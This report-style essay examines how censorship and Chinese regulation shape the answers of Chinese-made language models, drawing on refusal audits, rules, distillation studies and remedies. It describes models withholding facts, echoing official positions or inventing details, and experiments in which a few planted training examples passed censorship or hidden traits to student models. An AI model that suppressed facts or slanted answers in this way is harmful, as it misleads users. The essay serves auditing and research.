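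Even that test would miss information that has been deleted in every language. If no surviving text records the arrest of a village teacher, the model can't give the facts in either script, so its answers won't reveal a gap between the two.

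## Separate the effect of censored text from restrictions added by developers

A model that gives no facts about a protest in either script may never have learned them, or its developer may have trained it not to give them. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". But someone who asks Qwen about the square and gets no answer can't tell whether the facts are missing or withheld. Anyone who wants to repair the model needs to know, because missing facts have to come from new text, while different post-training may be enough to recover withheld ones.

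### Four places where an answer can be lost

ChinaTalk's 2024 article *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes two restrictions that Chinese developers probably add before they register a chatbot: post-training that brings its answers into line with official values, and a keyword filter around the finished model. Developers also filter the text before training, and censors have already removed some text from the web by then.

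| Where the answer is lost | Are the facts in the weights? | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship of the web | Only if the model learned them from other text | The same model in another language |
| The developer's filter on training text | Probably not, in any language | A model whose developer didn't filter |
| Post-training | Possibly | The same model before post-training |
| A filter around the finished model | Possibly | A downloaded copy of the same model |

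The second row doesn't fit the usual contrast between censored text and added restrictions, because the developer adds the filter but the model ends up with the same gaps as if a censor had deleted the pages. Such a filter can also remove foreign pages, which Chinese censors can't delete.

The form of a reply gives some clues about whether censored text or a developer's restriction shaped it. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish hard censorship, in which the user gets an error or a refusal, from soft censorship, in which the answer leaves something out. An error message usually comes from a filter around the model, so it isn't evidence of what the model learned. ChinaTalk found that the Chinese models Qianwen and Baichuan gave different answers on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, than on platforms aimed at users in China. If Hugging Face and those platforms ran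 the same version of a model, the training text can't explain the difference.

### What China's rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 4, services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and may not produce content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources and take "effective measures" to improve its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model with further training and report to the authorities.

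The measures set no numerical limit on unlawful training text. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), introduced one when it took effect on 1 November 2025. Before collecting data from a source, a provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. After collecting the data, the provider must repeat the check with the same limit, then filter all the remaining data before training.

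A source can be a website, a data supplier or a public dataset, so the limit can remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose two websites have 10,000 pages each, and forbidden content appears on 4% of the first site's pages and 6% of the second's. Filtering leaves 9,600 pages of the first site but removes the whole second site, including 9,400 harmless pages. The second site's keep rate is zero, so reweighting can't restore its text.

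"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 risks, including harming the national image but also copyright infringement, age discrimination and invasion of privacy. The standard allows foreign training data, which for this purpose includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, as long as the provider combines it "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard doesn't define a reasonable proportion.

The standard also requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of the 29 risks and two more that apply to specialised services. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to obtain illegal content, and it must answer all others. An appendix recommends two test sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should not. The second should include questions about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs".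 To comply, a model therefore has to answer many questions about Chinese politics in a way that passes the content rules, rather than refuse them all.

It isn't clear how strictly companies follow the standard. The "GB/T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, and its English translators doubt that the stricter parts can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so hard. But regulators use it when they register and test services, and Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft it. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, a study by the Central European institute CEIAS, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

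### 145 questions for nine models

In these studies, Chinese models differ most from other models in how often they refuse. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 the same 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from posts that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They generally asked each model every question 100 times, each time in a separate conversation. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

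| Model | Refusals | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | About 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key components of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The range for American models covers only the GPT models, because the two versions of Llama 2 sometimes replied in English.

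The refusal gap is much too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The accuracy gap is less consistent across models. In the regression in Pan and Xu's supplement, which is also the source of the Ernie Bot figure, neither BaiChuan nor ChatGLM was significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5. The automatic scoring also agreed with human judgement only 83% of the time, so a two-point difference means little. But BaiChuan's 8% may understate its inaccuracy. If it is a share of all replies, including refusals, then about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate.

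Another weakness is that the refusal count includes honest admissions of ignorance, because Pan and Xu's program looked for short replies with phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know".

### Can missing text explain the gap?

Pan and Xu used three comparisons to test whether something other than regulation could explain the refusals.

They first repeated the questions in English, except with Ernie Bot. If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused far less often in English, which has plenty of text on most of these subjects. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between the two languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is good evidence that censorship of the Chinese web is not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against missing text in general, since a developer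 may have filtered out the English pages too.

The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions from the list, which covered subjects such as Xi Jinping, China's charity law, the Great Famine and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The wider gap on more sensitive questions is therefore not simply due to Chinese models being weaker or more reluctant to answer questions in general, and different commercial goals can't easily explain it either.

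Answer lengths suggest the same conclusion. DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters on the less sensitive questions and about 400 on all 145, even with refusals excluded. GPT-4's average fell only slightly, from about 415 to 385.

I would expect the same result, however, from a model that had simply never seen the sensitive text.

Pan and Xu chose the 30 subjects partly by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information about them. A model trained only on the censored Chinese web would therefore have information about these subjects but not the others. The comparison is good evidence against commercial and technical explanations, but it can't show whether a model lacks information or withholds it.

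Chinese web censorship is decades old, so its effect on training text should not have changed suddenly when the measures took effect in August 2023, but the measures could have changed post-training and filters within months. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM from before the measures took effect. It refused 10% of the time, compared with 32% to 60% for the three later Chinese models. American models showed little change over the same period. These results are consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

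A model that lacks a fact tends to give a false answer unless post-training has trained it not to, so missing knowledge alone is unlikely to explain refusals. Refusal rates of 32% to 60% on political questions, with much lower rates on less sensitive ones, therefore suggest that developers added restrictions.

Pan and Xu conclude that regulation "may be an important factor" in the gap, but they don't claim that it caused the gap. They compared finished models from companies that differ in their data, engineering and goals, and the companies subject to the rules weren't chosen at random. Their comparisons show that the other explanations can't account for the whole gap, but each could still account for part of it.

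They also say the measures require government approval of every Chinese model before release, which overstates the requirement. Article 2 exempts models that a company or university doesn't offer to the mainland public, and Article 17 requires a security assessment only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A better test of regulation could compare the version of a model that a company offers in mainland China with an exempt version that it offers only abroad. Comparing versions of one company's model from before and after August 2023 would also help, because the developer would stay the same.

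### A Japanese scientist called Liu Xiaobo

Pan and Xu asked one of the Chinese models about Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese dissident who called for an end to one-party rule and won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison. Their question introduced him as a Nobel Peace Prize winner, but the model's answer described him as "a Japanese scientist" known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology and international politics.

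The model may have learned nothing about Liu and based its answer on the words in the question. The Peace Prize has gone to several opponents of nuclear weapons, so a weak model could have associated the prize with nuclear weapons and international politics.

A false answer about a dissident could also come from post-training. A model that has learned not to discuss the person may answer falsely instead of refusing, especially if its developer penalised both refusals and criticism of the government. Pan and Xu note that completely inaccurate answers can come from filtering or from sparse knowledge.

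The auditor should ask the question several times. If the replies variously describe Liu as a Japanese scientist, a Korean poet and a footballer, the model is probably producing details at random. If almost every reply gives the same false biography, that suggests the model learned it in training. The auditor should also ask about people who are equally obscure but not politically sensitive, such as minor foreign chemists. If the model gives false biographies for them just as often, no political explanation is needed for its answer about Liu.

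### The 2025 audit of DeepSeek

A model that rarely refuses to answer can still evade many questions. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 subjects taken from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China. DeepSeek gave no answer on 12 subjects (1.9%). Four of these triggered the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned an empty reply. On another 72 subjects (11.1%), DeepSeek answered without using any keywords from the question.

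These evasive answers were most common on legal institutions, politics and history. DeepSeek gave none on technology or the environment, although censors had removed articles on those subjects too. Its restrictions, or the gaps in its knowledge, therefore don't simply match what censors delete from social media.

Qiu and colleagues found neither problem on 20 harmless subjects, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. If DeepSeek failed on 13% of all subjects, sensitive or not, a sample of 20 would still contain no failures about 6% of the time. The harmless subjects also included the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the death of Queen Elizabeth II, which appear in far more text than a local Chinese scandal. DeepSeek gave evasive answers more often on specific events than on broad issues, possibly because the developer restricted those events or because its training data contained little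 about them.

Counting keywords is a crude measure, because an answer that uses synonyms scores zero and one that repeats a name and then praises the government scores above zero. The 11.1% is best read as the share of answers that visibly changed the subject.

DeepSeek's refusal rates of 1.9% in Qiu and colleagues' study and 36% in Pan and Xu's are hard to compare. A model can more easily give a vague reply when asked to comment on a social issue than when asked to describe a named dissident. Pan and Xu also counted written apologies as refusals, while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and empty replies.

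### Current models often answer with the official position

Most newer Chinese models rarely refuse to answer sensitive questions. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, reports that the company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of such questions in five languages or scripts. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models mostly answered, and often endorsed official positions. We would expect this if developers were following the 2025 standard, but the tests don't show that the standard caused it.

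However, the Chinese models did not always follow the Chinese government's position. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited the United Nations.

Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for the French model Mistral Small. Otherwise, the Chinese models repeated the official position, evaded the question or refused to answer. Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in a large gap between the Chinese models and the others, because it sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid foreign suppliers. However, it published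 its method and example answers.

DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions but only 22.5% of those in Waight and colleagues' newer audit. Refusal rates depend on the questions as well as the model, so auditors should compare models only on the same questions.

A model's score also depends on how refusals are counted. Vals AI rates answers from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable) and lets readers count a refusal as 0, as +1 or not at all. If a model refuses 60% of questions and its other answers average −0.2, these options give scores of −0.08, +0.52 and −0.2 respectively.

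The slant also appears in answers about other countries. Jarvis AI describes a reply in which Qwen 3.6 started with a fairly balanced account of censorship in the United States and ended by defending China's management of the internet. A simple block on sensitive Chinese subjects would not produce that, so the model must have acquired a more general tendency from either its training text or post-training. The Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, a Swedish report on models from ten China-linked companies, similarly found official guidance in answers about religion and culture.

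Explicit instructions are more direct evidence of a developer's restriction. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that Qwen had instructions to focus on China's achievements and "avoid any specific and negative statements", but to stay neutral about other countries. CEPA, an American think tank, explains that these instructions come from the model's own output. A model can invent such instructions, but it is hard to explain different rules for China and Belgium as a gap in the training text.

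### When the language changes the answer

Tests in several languages give conflicting results for Chinese models. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found the most propaganda in replies to Simplified Chinese prompts, less for Traditional Chinese and almost none for English. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), 15 of 17 models gave different positions on Taiwan's status in Chinese and English. But *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested Chinese chatbots on around 30 topics and found that switching languages did not avoid the censorship.

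The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Slant that a model learns from Chinese text should be weaker in English, as the experiments with state news suggest. A rule that a developer adds can apply in every language, and under the 2025 standard, developers should test each language a service supports. A more critical answer in English therefore suggests that the training text influenced the model, while an equally firm refusal in both languages suggests that the developer added a restriction. Neither pattern is conclusive, because developers may restrict Chinese answers more carefully than English ones.

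A developer's nationality is not conclusive evidence either. For *Europe, we have a problem*, the French journalist Mendès France (2026) collected more than 4,400 answers from models that European companies offer. Mistral Medium, built by a French company, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 replies in Chinese, but never in French or English. When asked in Chinese, the same company's Mistral Large 4 refused to write a tribute for the anniversary of 4 June 1989 and sometimes cited Chinese law. A French developer has no obvious reason to add such restrictions, so the models more likely learned this behavior from Chinese text or from the output of Chinese models.

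The same test included GLM, a Chinese model that Mistral also offers. Of its answers, 64% of those in Chinese and 47% of those in English were propaganda or refusals. If Mistral runs the model without the Chinese company's output filter, most of this behaviour must be in the weights. The test can't show whether the behaviour came from pretraining or post-training.

Vals AI also tested whether models adapt to their audience, by telling each model that a company in a particular country was using it. Chinese models generally became less favourable to China when told the company was in the United States. This adaptation may explain part of the gap between languages.

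### Look for the knowledge elsewhere

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* reports that some censored models retain facts they were trained to suppress. If a model correctly states an obscure fact even once, and the fact didn't come from the question or a web search, the model almost certainly learned it in training.

However, a model's failure to state a fact never proves that it hasn't learned the fact, and a single failure is very weak evidence. If a model gives a fact in 2% of its replies, ten replies will all lack it about 82% of the time, and even 100 replies will all lack it about 13% of the time.

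The facts must also be old enough to appear in the model's training text. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that in July 2025, during a scandal over lead poisoning among hundreds of children, DeepSeek gave only vague assurances about the government's response. A model whose training ended before that month could not have learned the details from its training text, so their absence is not evidence that the text was censored, although the answer's official tone is evidence of slant.

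Comparing a model before and after post-training is the most direct way to find out when a restriction appeared. PulseAugur's *LLM geopolitical bias stems from post-training, not data, study finds* summarises a study that did this for models from seven companies and found that most national bias appeared in post-training. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, bias in favour of China increased 18-fold, but the summary doesn't give the starting level, so the resulting bias could still be small. Ceron and colleagues, however, found that most of the open models they tested already had their political leanings before post-training. Their study didn't test Chinese restrictions, so both findings could be right.

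Many developers don't release the earlier version. If they do, and it can't give a fact that foreign models of similar size can, the fact was probably missing from the training text or too rare in it. Testing can't show whether a censor deleted the pages or the developer filtered them out to stay under the 5% limit, so the auditor needs the developer's records. Article 19 of the 2023 measures requires providers to explain the sources of their training data to Chinese regulators on request, but they have no such duty to anyone else.

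## Limit the spread of the distortion to later models

A language model's output can end up in the training text of later models, either because a developer trains a new model directly on an older one's answers or because a crawler collects model-written text that people have published. Governments may also publish more text once they know that models learn from it. Researchers have tested direct training in experiments. The evidence on published model text is patchier, and the claim about governments is mostly a prediction.

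### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job adverts and other documents and found Chinese organisations using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). An American student may therefore pick up a Chinese teacher's restrictions, and a Chinese student may pick up distortions that an American teacher learned from Chinese state media.

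DeepSeek distilled R1 into six small models using about 800,000 examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave these models 10,030 English questions about Chinese politics, chosen because R1 had failed to answer them properly. R1 had responded to most of them with a stock statement of the official position and refused the rest. The distilled models gave a stock statement or refused on only 0.15% to 0.30% of the questions.

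Distillation may not pass on censorship, or few of the 800,000 examples may have contained any. To find out, Naseh and colleagues added some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 other training examples. With 30 added, the student model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With ten added, it gave censored answers to 82% of the questions, and with ten that all used the same refusal, 98.5%.

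The student model trained with 30 added answers solved 81.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 84.6% for one trained without them, but did slightly better on a science test. An ordinary ability test would therefore not have revealed the change. The student model also gave more censored answers on other Chinese political subjects. However, it was built on Alibaba's Qwen, so it may have adopted the official position more easily than an American model would.

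*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) did find refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in the largest of DeepSeek's six students. It also found them in a compressed copy of a version that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove such refusals. Naseh and colleagues had measured a rate of just 0.15% for DeepSeek's largest student. The two teams used different questions, and an average over 10,030 questions can be low even if a model often refuses a few subjects.

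A teacher model may pass on other faults too. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 wrote less secure code when a request contained politically sensitive words, and that the largest student model often had the same problem to a greater degree. This is a rare sign that political restrictions might damage an unrelated skill, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

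### An American student with a Chinese teacher

In July 2026 the American company CTGT published a more realistic test in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026). The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to financial reasoning problems. They then asked both models 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question on a sensitive Chinese subject, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward, and one on a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored the answers for censorship from 0 to 100.

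The table gives the results for the 76 pairs on core political subjects. The gap is calculated only from pairs with two valid answers, so it can differ slightly from the difference between the averages.

| Model | Chinese subjects | Similar subjects elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on DeepSeek's answers | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
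| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on its own corrected answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

The student model showed no sign of the censorship in its teacher, DeepSeek. When asked about the Great Leap Forward, DeepSeek gave an answer that cited the weather and mismanagement as causes and included no death toll, while the student's answer described collectivisation and inflated grain quotas. The researchers ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, so a commercial service's filter can't have caused the omissions in DeepSeek's answer.

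Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported more cautiously that such students "don't always" follow the original's censorship. The caution is sensible because CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. All the training answers were about finance, so the student probably saw few of the answers that DeepSeek censors. The result shows that a developer can take one skill from a censored model without its political restrictions. The Taiwan experiment suggests that the student would have learned the censorship quickly if the examples had included modern Chinese history.

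The copy trained on its own corrected answers did just as well at finance, so CTGT could have avoided the Chinese teacher model. CTGT sells custom models to financial firms, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Removing political answers from the training set may not always be enough. In an experiment that Anthropic describes on its research blog, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference transferred only when the two models shared a base model, which could explain why nothing passed from DeepSeek to GPT-OSS.

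But *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) found that a tendency can pass between different base models. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them, then had both answer the same science and mathematics questions. They trained other models on only the correct answers. A smaller Qwen model avoided harm in 58.7% of test scenarios after training on the cautious copy's answers, and in 31.0% after training on the other copy's. IBM's Granite showed a similar gap. When the answers came from copies of a Mistral model instead, the effect was weaker, and Granite hardly changed.

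Having a third model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. Tang and Yen didn't test political slant, and their two teachers refused harmful requests about equally often, so the experiment can't show whether student models pick up refusals this way.

### Model-written text on the web

Model-written text already appears in encyclopedias. In 2024 Brooks and colleagues ran AI detectors on new Wikipedia articles and flagged more than 5% of the English ones, using settings that flagged 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. They did not study Chinese Wikipedia. Nobody seems to have traced a slanted chatbot answer to a web page and then into a later model.

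Repeated training on model output can make rare content disappear. Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training each generation of a small language model on text the previous generation had produced. The models lost the rarer parts of the original text first.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose 3 of 1,000 texts about a protest give the number of deaths, and a model trained on them writes 1,000 new texts, each with the same 0.3% chance of giving it. The chance that none of them does is

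$$(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 5\%$$

If each later model learns only from the previous one's texts, the number of texts that mention the death toll drifts at random, but once it reaches zero it stays there. The chance that the death toll has vanished is about 39% after five generations and 60% after ten. If 300 of the original texts had given it, the chance would be practically zero. Censorship can therefore make a common fact rare, and repeated training may then remove it. Real models would probably lose the fact sooner, because they tend to repeat common content more often than it appears in their training texts.

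Keeping the original text largely prevents this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse if each generation's output was added to the original data rather than replacing it. But censors delete the originals that would provide this protection. A developer who uses only recent crawls may have plenty of model-written text about the protest and none of the three texts that gave the death toll. Even if those three survive, they will be only 3 of 10,000 texts about the protest once the web has another 9,000 that omit the death toll. These are predictions, since nobody seems to have tested repeated training on censored text.

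Chatbots may also weaken encyclopedias by drawing away their readers. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier. It partly attributed the decline to search engines that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's text. Some readers become editors, so fewer visits could eventually lead to fewer articles. The page views alone aren't enough to show that this has happened, and the loss of contributors after China's 2005 block is a poor comparison because the block stopped people from editing as well as reading.

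### Governments that publish for models

Waight and colleagues believe that governments have so far influenced models mostly without intending to. They warn that this could change, because a government that sees its text affecting chatbots has a reason to publish more. They expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in training text and used mostly in one country.

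A government that controls its press can meet all of these conditions. State outlets also depend less on paying readers, so they can keep their articles free.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, comes closest to an observed case. It published millions of articles in 2024 but had few human readers. Several researchers suspect that the articles are meant for crawlers and chatbots, but they haven't proved it.

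A rise in state text does not by itself prove such a motive. Among the English state media pages that Li and colleagues studied, the share from government-controlled outlets was already rising years before ChatGPT. An official order or budget would be much better evidence, as would a sudden decision by state outlets to publish in languages few of their readers know.

### What an unbiased corpus would be

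Before correcting a corpus, a developer has to decide what it should look like. By 2021, computer scientists had ways to reduce gender stereotypes in embeddings, for example by making "doctor" equally close to "man" and "woman". That year, Yang and Roberts asked what the equivalent would be for democracy or surveillance, and how anyone would test it. The only unbiased corpus they could imagine was one that did not automatically exclude certain ideas.

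That standard covers how people write and collect text, and it doesn't require any particular balance of views. A corpus could meet it even if most of the text praised a government, as long as people wrote that text freely. The standard is also hard to check, because a developer rarely knows which ideas are missing. Facts are easier to check, since a model should be able to give the date of a dissident's arrest whatever its users think of the dissident.

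### What each remedy can repair

| Remedy | Missing facts | Slanted associations | Lower general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record where text came from | Helps find gaps | Helps find state text | No direct effect |
| Limit repeated state text | No | Partly | No, and careless filtering could make it worse |
| Add uncensored text in the same language | Yes, if someone wrote the facts down | Yes | Yes, if there is enough text |
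| Draw on other languages | Mostly well-known facts | Partly, but may add a foreign slant | Partly |
| Retrieve sources when answering | Yes, for that answer | Only a little | No |
| Train the model further | Unreliably, unless the model already knows them | Yes | Probably not |

Recording the sources of training data is useful mainly because the other remedies depend on it. A web address is not enough, since little of the official wording in CulturaX came from known government or news sites. A developer should also record when a crawler collected each page and which model wrote any synthetic text. Without such records, outsiders can sometimes identify which model's output was used to train another, but they need an earlier version of the trained model for comparison.

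Ahmed and colleagues advise developers to remove sanitized text, but using an automatic classifier to do this could also remove a lot of other text. Suppose 2% of 100,000 Chinese pages are state media text, and the classifier makes errors at the same rates as CensorshipDetector did on news articles. It would remove 1,860 of the 2,000 state media pages, but also 12,740 of the other 98,000. About seven in eight of the removed pages would not be state media text.

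Limiting repeated text in the training data is safer. The developer has to look for repeated passages inside pages that otherwise differ, because removing duplicate pages is not enough. CulturaX still contained plenty of official wording after its duplicate pages were removed.

Suppose 240 of 1,000 documents about a political leader use official wording and 10 criticise the leader. If the developer keeps only a quarter of the official ones, the ratio of critical to official documents rises from 1:24 to 1:6. But critical documents still make up only 1.2% of the remaining 820, up from 1%, and the filtering adds no new facts to the corpus.

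Uncensored text in the same language is the most useful remedy across all three harms, but there may not be much of it. Chinese Wikipedia is such a small part of CulturaX that a developer would have to repeat its text more than 12 times to match the amount of official wording, and the repetition would add no new facts. Old crawls, foreign newspapers' Chinese editions and paid access to independent news archives would provide more uncensored text. Text from Taiwan and Hong Kong would also help, although it would bring in the opinions of people there.

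If facts survive only in other languages, a developer could translate the documents into Chinese before training. This should work better than leaving them untranslated, because models are poor at recalling in one language what they learned in another. Translation can't recover an event that only local people wrote about, and the translated documents will keep the foreign writers' point of view.

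A company could silently translate each Chinese question into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. Waight and colleagues warn that forced translation would remove only "a visible symptom" of state influence. The model's weights would stay the same, but its Chinese and English answers would match, so auditors would lose one of their main ways of detecting slant. Any slant in the English answers would also reach Chinese users. Ahmed and colleagues used English as an intermediate language and found that it did not remove the slant completely.

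Retrieving sources lets a model give facts it never learned, but only if the search finds an uncensored page. Free articles from state media may be easier to find than independent ones behind a paywall. Even when the source is sound, the model's learned associations can slant the answer by affecting which parts of the source it includes and how it words them.

Further training works best when a model has the facts but withholds them. Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and called the result R1-1776. In Naseh and colleagues' test, R1-1776 did not refuse any of the 10,030 questions or give stock official answers, and it kept R1's reasoning ability.

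R1-1776's answers were not especially accurate, however. Naseh and colleagues compared them with full answers they had obtained from the original R1. GPT-4.1 rated R1's answer more accurate in 58% of comparisons, and another OpenAI model, o3, did so in 62.5%. In one case, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989 and a co-author of Charter 08. Training a model to answer every question can lead it to invent details where it used to refuse, so a developer should check whether its answers are accurate as well as whether it refuses, and repeat both checks after compressing the model.

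The method of further training also matters. When Tang and Yen tried to correct students of the risk-accepting teacher, training on examples of safe answers made them less cautious. Training on preferences between answers made them more cautious, but they still avoided harm less often than students of an ordinary teacher did after the same training. A developer who distils a slanted model should therefore not count on removing the slant afterwards.
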